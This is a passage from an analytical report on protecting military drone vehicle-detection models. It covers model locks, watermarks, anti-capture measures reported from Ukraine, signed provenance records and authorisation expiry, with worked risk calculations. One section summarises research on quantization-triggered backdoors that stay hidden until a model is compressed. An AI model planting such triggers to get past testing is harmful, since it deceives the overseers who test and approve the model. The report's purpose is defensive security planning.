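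Older results also vary. *Deep-Lock* (2020) reports that fine-tuning restored models protected by a rival hardware-keyed lock to 79% accuracy on one image set and 82% on another. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), about five rounds of retraining recovered most of the accuracy at one setting of the lock, but retraining failed to restore full accuracy at two others. *CHIP* (2025) claims to resist known removal attacks. Pei and colleagues propose a lock that adds disruptive noise inside the network unless the input carries a hidden credential, but they assume the attacker cannot read the running model's memory. An attacker who could read and edit the captured model might delete the noise.

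### What a watermark can show

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copy of its model. The army might train its detector to give odd labels to 20 secret images. An unrelated model that chose randomly among 10 labels would match all 20 with probability $10^{-20}$, so a model that matched them all would almost certainly be a copy.

The watermark has no effect while the model is in use. On an enemy drone, the stolen detector would find the army's trucks as well as it did before the theft, because nothing in the drone checks who owns the model. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) states that watermarks "cannot prevent the unauthorized use of a stolen model" and proposes a lock tied to particular hardware instead.

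Most research on watermarks addresses copyright disputes, which an army is unlikely to pursue. But if the army found its watermark in the wreckage of an enemy drone, it would know that a version of its model had leaked and could replace it. A different mark on each drone might also identify which lost drone the leaked model came from, but the army would then have to test and sign 400 slightly different models.

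### Measures reported from Ukraine

Euromaidan Press, summarising an article by Forbes contributor Vikram Mittal, reports that Russian forces have found malware in captured Ukrainian drones. It reportedly burns out a USB port, prevents the captor from installing new software, or reveals the location of whoever flies the drone again. The evidence is weak, consisting of a video on social media and a Reddit post describing it, with no official confirmation or independent examination of the code. Even if the account is accurate, the malware mainly prevents reuse of the drone and would not stop an examiner from removing the storage and reading an unencrypted model.

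There is better evidence for an explosive charge on a Russian drone. Khomenko's *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* describes a Molniya that came down about 40 kilometres from the front line. Its main warhead failed to explode, and Ukrainian engineers found a separate 75-gram block of TNT attached to its Starlink satellite terminal. Photographs of the charge make its existence fairly credible, but both the photographs and the account come from a single Telegram channel. The channel's claim that such devices are becoming common in Russian drones has much less support.

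The charge was apparently meant to destroy the terminal, and the account doesn't mention a model. A working charge beside the computer could also destroy the model's weights, but this one had evidently not gone off when the engineers photographed it. Carrying a charge also makes the drone heavier and endangers its ground crew as well as its captors.

### Is protection worthwhile on a cheap drone?

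The army has reasonable grounds for leaving protection out. It expects to lose small drones, and many strike drones destroy their own computers. Shielding adds weight, which reduces range or payload. Zhao and colleagues also list limited computing power and battery life among the constraints on edge devices. The enemy may also have the public model the detector was built from, and the army may replace the detector within weeks.

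The opposing case is that the drone's price is the wrong comparison. All 400 drones in the example carry the same detector, so the enemy needs to read only one. If the enemy can read a share $r$ of lost drones, and each loss is independent, the chance that it obtains at least one copy from $n$ losses is:

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

If the enemy can read the model on one in five lost devices, it has an 89% chance of obtaining at least one copy after ten losses. If encryption and secure boot cut the readable share to one in 50, the chance falls to 18% after ten losses but reaches 87% after 100. Protection delays the first copy without ruling it out. The delay is most of the benefit, because the enemy learns little new from a second copy of the same version.

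The calculation also shows that partial protection is much less effective than full protection. If a tenth of the drones stayed unprotected, the overall readable share would be 3.8% instead of 2%, so the enemy would get its first copy in roughly half the time.

At an invented cost of $30 per drone, protecting the fleet would cost $12,000, probably less than collecting new images and testing a replacement detector. Mittal says that malware needs no additional physical resources. Locked ports, secure boot and encryption also need little or no extra hardware on processors that already support them, so it is hard to justify leaving them out, even on an expendable drone. Tamper sensors and explosive charges add weight to every flight, so they make more sense on larger drones or on those carrying something the rest of the fleet does not. The army can also limit what is lost with each drone, for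 example by loading terrain images only for the area it will fly over.

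## How can users know which model they are running?

If an army learns that version 7.1 of its drones' detector misses trucks in snow, a technician at a forward base with twelve drones needs to know which of them carry that version. File names are poor evidence, because anyone can rename a file. A provenance record is a signed account of a model's data, training, changes, tests and approvals, tied by hashes to the exact files it describes. With such records, the technician can match each drone's files to a version, and the army can look up how that version was made and tested.

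### The case for keeping records

The argument has three premises:

1. A fleet ends up carrying several versions of a model at once.
2. Nobody can reliably identify a version from its behaviour.
3. To recall a faulty version or investigate a failure, the owner has to know which version each device was running.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports that developers created about 100,000 model repositories on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2022 and 1.1 million in 2025. Even an army that controls its own fleet and allows only one version will have older versions on some drones, because some are always in repair or out of contact. If each update misses a random tenth of the 400 drones, about 360 carry the newest version, 36 the one before and 4 something older. A unit with ten drones and one technician needs a formal record much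 less.

Behaviour is a poor guide to the version because different files can behave identically. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) compared five models with full-precision copies converted for use with other software. The copies gave the same answers as the originals on all 7,854 images tested for each image model and all 1,938 sentences tested for the text model. The version still matters for security, because a flaw in one of those software packages would affect only the devices that used it.

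A well-chosen test can still separate many versions. If two versions disagree on 1% of images, 300 random images have a 95% chance of exposing a difference. An engineer who has both versions can do better by picking a few images on which they disagree. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* proposes a set of probe inputs for catching changes made by conversion. But this works only for versions the engineer already has. A backdoored copy could give the usual answer to every probe, even though its hash would differ.

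The need to identify models in a recall is clearest when developers build on each other's models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged, and found 3,757 of them named in the code of at least one software project. Many of the flags concern file formats that can run hidden code when a program loads them, so testing the models' answers would not reveal the problem. Developers had also retrained flagged models into 419 new ones. One text classifier had 24 such descendants, and only four had moved to a safer format. The warning on the original model's page did not carry over to its descendants.

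The army could replace the software on all 400 drones without identifying the affected ones. That may be the quickest response, provided the replacement doesn't come from the same flawed base model. But if a drone reports a civilian bus as a military vehicle and then crashes, investigators still need to know what it was running that day. For a small fleet, a list matching model hashes to drones may be enough for a recall, while the fuller record is mainly useful for finding inherited faults and explaining failures.

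### A sample record

This invented record covers the version that replaces 7.1. It shortens the hashes, which would normally run to 64 characters.

| Field | Sample entry | How someone else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Vehicle detector 7.2, replacing 7.1 | Compare with the record for 7.1 |
| Base model | Public detector, downloaded 3 March 2026, hash 5e07…; original training data unknown | Hash the saved download |
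| Datasets | 180,000 images from army drones and 20,000 from a supplier; a hash for each set | Hash the archive; inspect a sample of labels |
| Training run | 14 September 2026, army computing centre; code version, settings and engineer; resulting weights, hash a41c… | Repeat the run, at high cost and perhaps with slightly different weights |
| Conversion | 32-bit decimals to 8-bit integers; converter version; 1,000 calibration images, hash 77b2… | Repeat the conversion |
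| Files on the drone | Converted weights, c93d…; preprocessing, 18fe…; runtime, 602a…; settings, d4b8… | Hash the files on the drone |
| Tests | Converted files on the drone's type of computer: 92% of 10,000 images correct; backdoor scan found nothing | Repeat the tests |
| Permitted uses | Marking vehicles for a human operator, in daylight; no automatic targeting | Ask the approver |
| Approver | Army model approval office, signing key 12 | Check the signature |
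| Valid | 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027 | Check the signature and a trusted clock |

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, divides such entries into three kinds of claim. Integrity claims give a model's hash, provenance claims describe how it was made and from what, and property claims describe the result, such as its score on a test. Anyone with the model file can check an integrity claim in seconds. Checking the other two kinds requires archives, computing time and expertise, so most readers of the record will rely on whoever signed it.

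### From the developer to the drone

Verification takes four steps:

1. The developer hashes every file, puts the hashes in one list, and signs the list together with the rest of the record.
2. The approving authority hashes the files it received, checks the test results, adds the permitted uses and dates, and countersigns.
3. Before loading the model, the drone checks both signatures with public keys it already holds. It then hashes its own files and loads the model only if every hash matches.
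4. The drone reports what it loaded.

One signature over the whole list is safer than a separate signature on each file. With separate signatures, an intruder could combine the new weights with the old preprocessing code, and both files would pass even though nobody had tested them together. The Coalition for Secure AI also advises users to verify a model immediately before loading it, since a check at download cannot detect later changes to the stored file.

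The report in the last step is an example of attestation, a device's signed evidence of which software and model it has loaded. As the drone starts up, each stage hashes the next before running it and stores the result in a security chip. The program that loads the model stores the model's hash there too. A ground station then sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and the stored hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. The ground station compares the hashes with the approved ones. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old report.

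Attestation depends on the start-up sequence described earlier. If an intruder has altered the program that hashes the model, that program can load one model and store the hash of another, although the previous stage should record an unexpected hash for the altered program. An attestation report describes the model as it was loaded, so it does not reveal later changes to the weights in memory. A drone that keeps radio silence in flight can send its report only before take-off or after landing.

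### The tested file and the file that flies

If a laboratory tests and signs only the full-precision model, its signature does not cover the converted file on the drone. The army could sign that file too, on the assumption that conversion changes nothing important. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* suggests that this assumption is often safe when only the format changes and the model stays at full precision.

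Compression to 8 bits is much less predictable. The same researchers compressed one set of weights for EfficientNet, an image classifier, with two converters. One changed the model's answer for 16.97% of images and the other for 98.13%. An ordinary accuracy test would have exposed both failures, but it can miss smaller changes if new errors offset corrected ones. In *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026), an 8-bit classifier on a Jetson Orin NX was right 75%, 94% or 95% of the time, depending on how the researchers had produced it.

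Compressed models are sometimes more accurate than the originals, and moving a model to different hardware can also change its results. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, found the 8-bit version more accurate than the 32-bit one in 41 of 104 comparisons. One model in *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) lost 3.24 percentage points on a Jetson at 16 bits, while the others lost less than 0.4. The researchers traced the loss to a single operation that gave different results after the move to the Jetson. For *PanoDent-KD* (2026), researchers moved a detector for dental X-rays from a desktop computer to an Orin. Its predictions failed their limits for agreement between the two machines even before conversion, while the conversion on the Orin passed.

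An attacker can also exploit the gap. Quantization rounds weights, so a harmless full-precision model may become the same compressed model as a malicious one. With steps of 0.1, for example, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, used this effect to build models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At 16 bits, the researchers measured no confusion of friend and foe. After compression, one model swapped them in up to 85.02% of cases.

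These messages were synthetic, and their regular wording may have made the corruption easier to learn. The attack also assumes that the army tests only the uncompressed model, and it works less reliably if the attacker guesses the wrong compression method. But the same principle applies to image models. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated an earlier attack on image classifiers, in which the backdoor became active only at reduced precision. At 8 bits, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. Scanning the uncompressed model for backdoors would be a weak safeguard against such attacks, and *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) notes that most backdoor defences have been evaluated only on full-precision models.

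The army can close the gap by converting the model first, then testing and signing the converted files on the drone's type of computer. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a paper on fruit detection, took the first two steps. It built each converted model on the computer used for evaluation, then measured accuracy again. By contrast, *CrowdCC* measured accuracy with files built for a large server and used the Jetson only to measure speed and energy. That is reasonable for a benchmark but not enough to approve a drone.

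Building the files separately on each of the 400 drones might produce files that differ, in which case no single approved hash would match them all. It would be simpler to build once on a reference drone and copy the result to drones with identical hardware and software.

### Signatures, lists and credentials

Three existing instruments cover parts of the sample record.

| Instrument | What it records | What is missing | Evidence of use |
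|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | The hash of every file, with one signature over the list | Standard fields for data, training and tests | Publishers sign models on at least one large site |
| AI bill of materials | Components, such as datasets, base models, licences and software | Often most of the detail, and protection against changes unless someone signs it | Mainly research tools and proposals |
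| C2PA credentials | File hashes, base model and datasets, with a signature | Detailed guidance on training records and combined models | Examples in official guidance |

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) develops shared security tools for the software industry. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first full release of OpenSSF's signing software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* in April 2025. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) described the format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It can cover weights, settings and datasets together, but they listed fields for training data and model version as future work.

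Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) adds that Google's Kaggle site has integrated the format. Both accounts come from organisations that helped create the format. Nvidia signs each model just before publication, after training and optimisation, so the signature does not protect against an insider who altered the model earlier. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends an additional signature as soon as training ends.

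Signing is useful only if somebody verifies the signatures. In an independent study, Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in code that uses the flagged models, and none of the patterns included a hash or provenance check. Their method would miss a check that only a few developers perform, and people who use publicly flagged models may be less careful than most. The study does not measure how an army's contractors behave, but its findings are a reason to make the drone verify signatures automatically.

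An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, modelled on the lists that software companies already keep. Erfan and colleagues ran a tool that generates such lists on 97,940 Hugging Face models. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none exceeded 69. Only 39% named any dataset. Almost every list had a description, but just 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Since the researchers generated the lists themselves, these figures measure how much developers disclose, not how many organisations use such lists. Some gaps may also be due to the tool, which left fields such as intended use empty for all 97,940 models, probably because it failed to find the information rather than because no developer had disclosed it.

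Military use has so far only been proposed. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy lieutenant, suggests that every model passed between the US armed services should carry a bill of materials with seven parts, including its training history, its software dependencies and the results of adversarial tests. Courtney gives no cost estimate and reports no trial. None of the seven parts is specifically a list of file hashes, an approver or a validity date, so the army in the example would have to add them.

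C2PA is a technical standard for tracing the origin of photographs and videos, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends it to models. A model's credential lists its "ingredients" and can include a hash for each. For a retrained detector, the ingredients would be the base model and the new images, so an investigator could trace the model back through earlier versions. The credential can also include attestation from the computers that trained the model. The guidance leaves fuller training details and combinations of several models for later, and reports no deployments.

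An army could combine these formats by writing its record as a bill of materials and signing it and the drone's files together with one OpenSSF signature. That format allows custom fields, such as permitted uses and validity dates, but these help only if the drone's software reads and applies them.

### What a valid record cannot rule out

A valid signature doesn't protect against the poisoned training images described earlier, because the army would sign the resulting detector without knowing about the poisoning. But if someone later traces the poisoning to one supplier, the army can use its records to find every version trained on that supplier's images.

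A thief with a signing key can sign any file, and every drone will accept it. If each file needs two signatures, and the developer and the approving authority store their keys separately, the thief must steal both. The Coalition for Secure AI describes certificates that expire soon after signing as an emerging alternative to long-lived keys. These certificates shorten the time in which a stolen key is useful, but a drone then needs trustworthy evidence of when each signature was made.

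False entries are harder to detect. A developer may claim to have run a test that never took place, or copy last month's dataset list by mistake. Signing protects these entries from undetected changes but does not check whether they are true. C2PA's own example of a model credential lists the format of a binary weights file as XML text, an error that signing would not correct. The signature does identify who made a false claim, which may discourage lying. Several research systems generate entries automatically during training. One of these, AICert, described by Erfan and colleagues, uses proof from the hardware to link the training settings, dataset hashes and finished model. This would reveal that a dataset had been substituted, but not that the correct dataset contained a wrong label.

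If the publisher of an open model never disclosed its training data, the model's history may be impossible to recover. The army can then record only what it downloaded, when and from where, and mark the rest as unknown. This record can still be used to identify the file if the model is later recalled. The army could instead train a detector from scratch on images of known origin, but this costs more and may produce a weaker model.

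An enemy who captured a complete record could also use its test results, broken down by weather and vehicle type, to learn where the detector fails without running the experiments described earlier. Each drone should therefore carry only what it needs for its own checks, namely the file hashes, hardware type, permitted settings, dates and signatures. The full record can stay at headquarters, linked to the drone's shorter record by a hash. The army should add a long random number to the full record before hashing it. Otherwise, an enemy who could guess most of the contents might confirm a guess at the rest by computing the same hash.

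Even the short version can reveal whether the army has replaced a detector that the enemy has been studying. If the enemy captures a second drone and finds the same hashes as on the first, it knows that the detector has not changed. Unencrypted attestation reports can reveal the same thing to anyone listening by radio.

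## Why should a model's authorisation expire?

The sample record for version 7.2 of the army's detector was valid for three months. An authorised lifetime is a stated period of this kind, together with the conditions within which a particular model version may be used. In practice, the word "lifetime" can mean a date, a rule or a lock:

- A date in a record shows when the approval ends, but nothing happens on that day unless somebody acts.
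- A rule requires people to act on the date, for example by removing the model from every drone. A commander can still ignore or waive it.
- A technical lock stops a drone from running the model after the date, whatever its users want.

A lock can work without an expiry date. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes VGI-9, a widely used targeting system for small Ukrainian drones, which needs a PIN before each mission. An enemy who captures the drone without the PIN cannot use its targeting functions, but the report mentions no time limit. The arguments for expiry mainly support having a rule that authorisation expires. Whether a lock should enforce that rule is a separate decision, because a lock can fail when the system is needed.

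No well-known public proposal seems to call for fixed expiry dates on military neural networks, but some come close by tying approval to current evidence. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, discusses weapons whose permission to attack narrows when they can no longer observe their surroundings well enough. It also proposes testing whether stale evidence can carry over when the version changes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls for monitoring after deployment and for validation standards that governments keep revising.

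### The argument for a date

The argument has four premises:

1. Every sortie gives the enemy another chance to obtain a readable copy of the model.
2. The enemy needs time to turn that copy into a working deception.
3. The model's accuracy tends to fall as the war changes.
4. An approval rests on a review of particular conditions, and those conditions may end before anyone withdraws the approval.

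If these conditions hold, the owner should decide in advance when to stop relying on a version of the model, instead of waiting for evidence that something has gone wrong.

An expiry date takes effect whether or not anyone notices a capture. Revoking a version once the enemy captures it requires knowing about the capture, and an army that loses a drone over enemy territory often cannot tell whether it burned or reached a laboratory. Nor could the example army revoke a version after every loss, because it loses a drone every two and a half days on average and could not test and distribute a new detector each time. Four in five of those replacements would also be unnecessary, because the enemy would have recovered nothing readable.

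Expiry only protects the army's drones from being deceived. An enemy who mounts the captured detector on its own aircraft can keep using it for years, because the expiry rule applies only to the army's users.

### The fleet calculation

With one drone lost per 100 sorties and one in five of those readable, each sortie has a 0.002 chance of giving the enemy a copy. At 40 sorties a day, the fleet flies 1,200 in 30 days. The chance of at least one readable capture is:

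$$1 - 0.998^{1200} \approx 91\%$$

A copy is of little use for deceiving the fleet if the army replaces the version before the enemy can exploit it. Suppose exploitation takes 20 days. To overtake a 30-day lifetime, the enemy has to capture a readable drone in the first 10 days. In general, with a chance $p$ per sortie, $s$ sorties a day, a lifetime of $L$ days and an exploitation time of $E$ days, where $L$ is longer than $E$:

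$$\Pr[\text{overtaken}] = 1 - (1-p)^{s(L-E)}$$

For a 30-day lifetime this gives $1 - 0.998^{400}$, or about 55%. For 90 days it gives $1 - 0.998^{2800}$, or about 99.6%.

These percentages understate the benefit of the shorter lifetime, because they count a version that the enemy can exploit for one day the same as one it can exploit for two months. The average number of exposed days is more informative. With $\lambda = 0.08$ readable captures a day, it is approximately:

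$$(L - E) - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda (L-E)}}{\lambda}$$

| Lifetime | Chance of being overtaken, if exploitation takes 20 days | Average days exposed | Chance of being overtaken, if exploitation takes 10 days | Average days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0% | 0 | 27% | 0.6 |
| 30 days | 55% | 3 | 80% | 10 |
| 60 days | 96% | 28 | 98% | 38 |
| 90 days | 99.6% | 58 | 99.8% | 68 |

If exploitation takes 20 days, four successive 90-day versions would leave the fleet exposed for about 230 days of the year, compared with about 37 days for twelve 30-day versions. On these figures, the three-month lifetime in the sample record is much too long.

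Protecting the hardware makes longer lifetimes more acceptable. If encryption and secure boot cut the readable share to one in 50, the chance of being overtaken falls to 8% for a 30-day lifetime and 43% for a 90-day one. An army that cannot replace its detector every month therefore has more reason to encrypt it.

The calculation assumes that sorties are independent, so one readable capture makes another no more or less likely. Real losses tend to cluster, for example when the enemy brings up a new jammer. If readable copies always arrived in pairs, with the same average number overall, the chance of the enemy getting at least one during a 30-day lifetime would drop from 55% to about 33%, because captures would happen on half as many occasions. If the new jammer instead doubled the rate of losses, the chance would rise to 80%. The calculation also assumes that all 400 drones change version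 on the same day, but any drone that misses the update stays exposed for longer.

Replacing a model helps only if the new version does not share the weakness. If version 7.3 is version 7.2 with a few hundred extra training images, a pattern designed to fool 7.2 may well fool 7.3 too. Such patterns can work even between different models. The enemy could then deceive the new version from its first day, and the expiry date would have achieved nothing. Before release, the army should test each new version on whatever is known to have fooled the previous one. It cannot test patterns it has not seen, so it may also want to vary the training images or the network's design.

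### Do AI tools shorten the 20 days?

The 20-day figure is invented, and the true one probably varies a great deal. One plausible breakdown is five days to get the drone to a laboratory, five to get the model running with its original preprocessing, five to search for a pattern that defeats it, and five to paint the trucks. AI coding tools could speed up the two middle stages but would do little for transport or painting. If they cut the middle stages to almost nothing, exploitation would take 10 days, and 80% of the time the enemy would finish before a 30-day lifetime ended. The army could compensate by shortening the lifetime to 14 days.

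The public evidence on this is indirect. CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone* (2026) describes a case from a threat report by the US AI company Anthropic. A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Anthropic's Claude model to help write software for a swarm of strike drones. The software could let a drone choose its own targets, including people. The developers trained it on Ukrainian combat footage collected online and sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". The case suggests that AI tools can help a small group with this kind of engineering. But the team was building its own software, not exploiting a captured model, and CNA does not report how much time Claude saved.

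IO+'s *Protecting Europe’s drones from being captured, cracked or copied* (2026) reports Andreas Thull's claim that reverse engineering is getting cheaper. Thull works for Emproof, which sells protection against it. His example is a free NSA tool that reconstructs approximate source code from a finished program. He calls the tool new, but the agency's best-known tool of this kind, Ghidra, dates from 2019. Such a tool would help an enemy understand the detector's preprocessing code, but it would be less useful for the weights, which are numbers that an enemy can simply load and run.

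### How fast do fielded models go out of date?

Several models used in Ukraine lost value when the war changed. In 2022 a volunteer team called Avengers, which later joined the Ministry of Defence, trained models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads, which helped it track Russian columns. When Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, their vehicles stopped moving freely along most roads. The models became less useful because there were fewer convoys to film, though their accuracy on roadside footage may not have changed. The team turned to drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at different sizes, angles and resolutions.

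Narrow training may also make models go out of date faster. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Ukrainian developers often retrain open-source models on images from a specific sector of the front and for a specific type of drone. This should improve accuracy there, but the model may be unsuitable if the unit moves to another sector. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that developers have reason to keep military models narrow, because a model trained to find military buses should not start detecting school buses. However, a narrow model may not recognise a real target that has been repainted. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls this dependence on specific features "brittleness".

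Cheap changes can have the same effect. In 2023 Russia began placing tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings.

The clearest retraining interval comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound. When a new type of weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train on, and then updates every station remotely. CSIS does not say how long the training and testing take, so the full cycle is presumably longer. Zvook also has an easier task than the army, because its stations stand on friendly ground and stay connected. For target recognition, CSIS says only that Ukrainian engineers retrain frequently to keep up with decoys and camouflage. Its study of Russia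 describes companies that serve both civilian and military customers and retrain their models continuously.

None of these accounts measures the accuracy of a deployed model over time. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that retraining public models on combat data raised the odds of hitting a target three- or four-fold. This figure probably reflects automatic guidance as well as retraining, since pilots steering small strike drones by hand usually succeed on only 10% to 15% of missions. The figure also does not show how much of the gain remained a month or a year later.

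An army could measure the decay by labelling fresh images at regular intervals and testing the current version on them. Avengers already keeps a separate test set that includes vehicles under nets, in bushes and in different colours. But if a detector is right 92% of the time, its measured accuracy will typically vary by about 2 percentage points between samples of 200 images, so a real fall of 2 points would be hard to see. With 2,000 images, the typical variation is 0.6 points.

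### Approvals that outlast their conditions

A model may also become unsuitable without any loss of accuracy on its original test. If the army tested version 7.2 only on snow-free ground, its approval gives little indication of how well the detector will work in January. The army could end the authorisation at the first lasting snow, even if the expiry date is weeks away.

Expiry also forces somebody to check whether an old review still applies. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a new review after substantial updates, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the directive does not define "substantial" or state how often retrained models need re-evaluation. A series of small updates could therefore make a model very different from the version that reviewers examined, without any single update triggering a new review. An end date would limit how long this could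 continue.

Legal review raises the same problem under greater time pressure. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium exercise in which targeting software stopped recognising enemy tanks after the enemy put tyres on them. It argues that armies should be able to respond to such tricks quickly, "sometimes in hours, not weeks or months", and raises the question of when such a response needs a new legal review.

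These considerations may produce different limits for the same model, and the earliest should apply. Suppose the risk of capture justifies a limit of 30 days. The detector loses one point of accuracy a month and the army can tolerate a loss of two, which gives a limit of 60 days. The authorisation should then last 30 days, or less if the snow comes sooner. For a model on a guarded base, where capture is unlikely, the 60-day limit might apply instead.

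### Mines and computer systems

International law already sets time limits for one kind of weapon that leaves its owner's control. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1996 agreement, covers anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or artillery. At least 90% of activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs down. With both features, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

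The protocol is a useful precedent for building a time limit into a device before releasing it, and for specifying how often the limit may fail. It is a poor guide to how long a model's lifetime should be, because the mine limits protect people, especially civilians, who might step on a mine after it has served its purpose, while a model's lifetime would mainly protect the army's own operations. A dead battery also disables a mine no matter who holds it, whereas deleting a model from the army's drones leaves the enemy's copy intact.

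Military computer systems offer a closer comparison. In the United States, a senior official has to accept a system's security risks and issue an authorisation to operate before the system goes into use. The Department of Defense has traditionally limited these authorisations to three years, unless the owner monitors the system's security continuously. The rules require officials to renew the authorisation or take the system out of service, but the system does not switch itself off when its authorisation lapses.

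Three years would be far too long for the example fleet, whose devices are more likely than office computers to fall into enemy hands. But the exception for continuous monitoring works well for the accuracy limit. If the army regularly tests its detector on fresh images, it can safely extend that limit while the results stay good. Monitoring can't replace the capture limit, because the detector may do well on ordinary images while the enemy prepares a pattern that defeats it.

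### What if the model expires in combat?

The most serious objection is that a drone may lose its detector when a unit needs it. If one drone in 20 missed each update and a lock disabled the old version, about two of the day's 40 sorties would fly without a detector. If no lock enforced the rule, the commander could accept the risk and fly with the old version.

The better choice depends on what the model does. Suppose the enemy has a pattern that hides a truck on 40% of passes. An operator watching the video would still benefit from a detector that finds the truck on the other 60%, especially as most trucks may not carry the pattern. But if a drone chooses its own targets and its old model mistakes buses for military vehicles in new conditions, having no model may be safer. An army could therefore let an expired detector continue to mark vehicles for a human, with a warning on the screen,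 but bar its use for selecting targets to attack.

An enemy could also exploit the expiry date. The Modern War Institute raises a similar objection to its own approach, that an enemy who knows jamming will narrow a weapon's permissions may jam continuously to create a safe area. In the fleet example, the enemy could read the model's validity dates from a captured drone, jam updates in the last few days, and attack once the detectors expire. The army can weaken this tactic by distributing each new version well before the old one expires and by giving different units different expiry dates.

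### Rushed replacements

Frequent replacement creates its own risks. If each new version has a 2% chance of a serious defect that testing misses, four versions a year give an 8% chance of at least one such defect, and twelve give 22%. Each release also gives an intruder another opportunity to tamper with the update, and adds another version to track.

Data preparation limits how quickly an army can safely replace a model. Labelling takes so much work that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence relied on help from volunteers and companies. Its database now holds millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. The value of that data will depend heavily on how well it is annotated. An army without such a collection may struggle to produce a well-tested detector every month.

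The army could reduce the pressure of an expiry date by preparing one version ahead. While version 7.2 is in use, the army trains and tests 7.3 and keeps it off the drones so that the enemy cannot capture it. If 7.3 fails its tests, the army still has time to fix it or to deliberately extend 7.2's lifetime. The reserve version will be slightly out of date when it enters service, but it will have been fully evaluated. If testing takes longer than the planned lifetime, the army should choose a longer lifetime and protect the hardware better instead of skipping tests.

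### Dependence on a supplier

If only the manufacturer can renew a model's authorisation, the manufacturer can decide whether the army's drones keep working. It might raise its price, go bankrupt or object to how the army uses the model.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned a related kind of dependence. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance, or for fully autonomous lethal weapons until the models could be guaranteed not to attack civilians or friendly soldiers by mistake. The Pentagon, meanwhile, was trying to remove barriers to military use of AI. On 27 February it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, barring it from doing business with military contractors, and allowed six months to remove its models from military systems.

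Hiebert, who criticises the Pentagon's approach, describes its dispute with Anthropic as one over permitted uses and future contracts, and does not mention either side claiming that Anthropic could disable models already in military use. The dispute still shows how hard it can be to stop using a model quickly. US forces reportedly relied on Claude for operations in Iran hours after the designation, because it performed important functions within a larger planning system.

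In such a dispute, a supplier may reasonably refuse to support uses for which it considers its model unsafe, and it may know the model's weaknesses better than the customer does. A military can reasonably answer that a private company should not be able to influence an operation by withholding a renewal. OpenAI, which signed a replacement contract, limited its models to cloud services so that customers could not build them directly into weapons. A cloud provider can generally cut off access to a model on its own servers. A model stored on a drone normally keeps running without the supplier, but an expiry lock that only the supplier could renew would give the supplier similar control.

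The army can avoid this by keeping the authority to renew for itself, and by requiring the supplier to hand over the weights, training code and test data needed to produce a successor. Building on an open model also helps. The Ukrainian developers described by Breaking Defense start mostly from free open-source models, so they can retrain their detectors without the original developer's permission.

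## How can an expiry date be enforced on a device out of contact?

A drone with no radio link has to check its own model's expiry date, using a signed authorisation and whatever clock it carries. The authorisation is a short file that can travel separately from the model. This invented one covers version 7.2 of the army's detector, with the lifetime cut from three months to 30 days:

| Field | Entry |
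|---|---|
| Model | Version 7.2, release number 72; hash of the signed file list, 3be8… |
| Devices | Drones 201 to 212 |
| Start | 1 November 2026 |
| End | Midnight at the end of 30 November 2026 |
| Conditions | Marking vehicles for a human operator; no automatic targeting |
| At expiry | Keep marking vehicles for up to seven days, with a warning on the screen |
| Signature | Army model approval office, key 12 |

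Before loading the model, the drone works through these steps:

1. It checks the signature and the model's hashes, as it does for the provenance record.
2. It looks for its own serial number in the list of devices.
3. It compares the release number with the highest one it has ever accepted.
4. It compares the current time with the start and end dates.
5. If everything matches, it loads the model and enables only the permitted functions.

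The drone repeats the time check before each take-off. A field computer that runs for weeks without restarting might repeat it every hour. A person still has to check some conditions. For example, software can keep automatic targeting switched off, but it can't reliably detect the first lasting snow.

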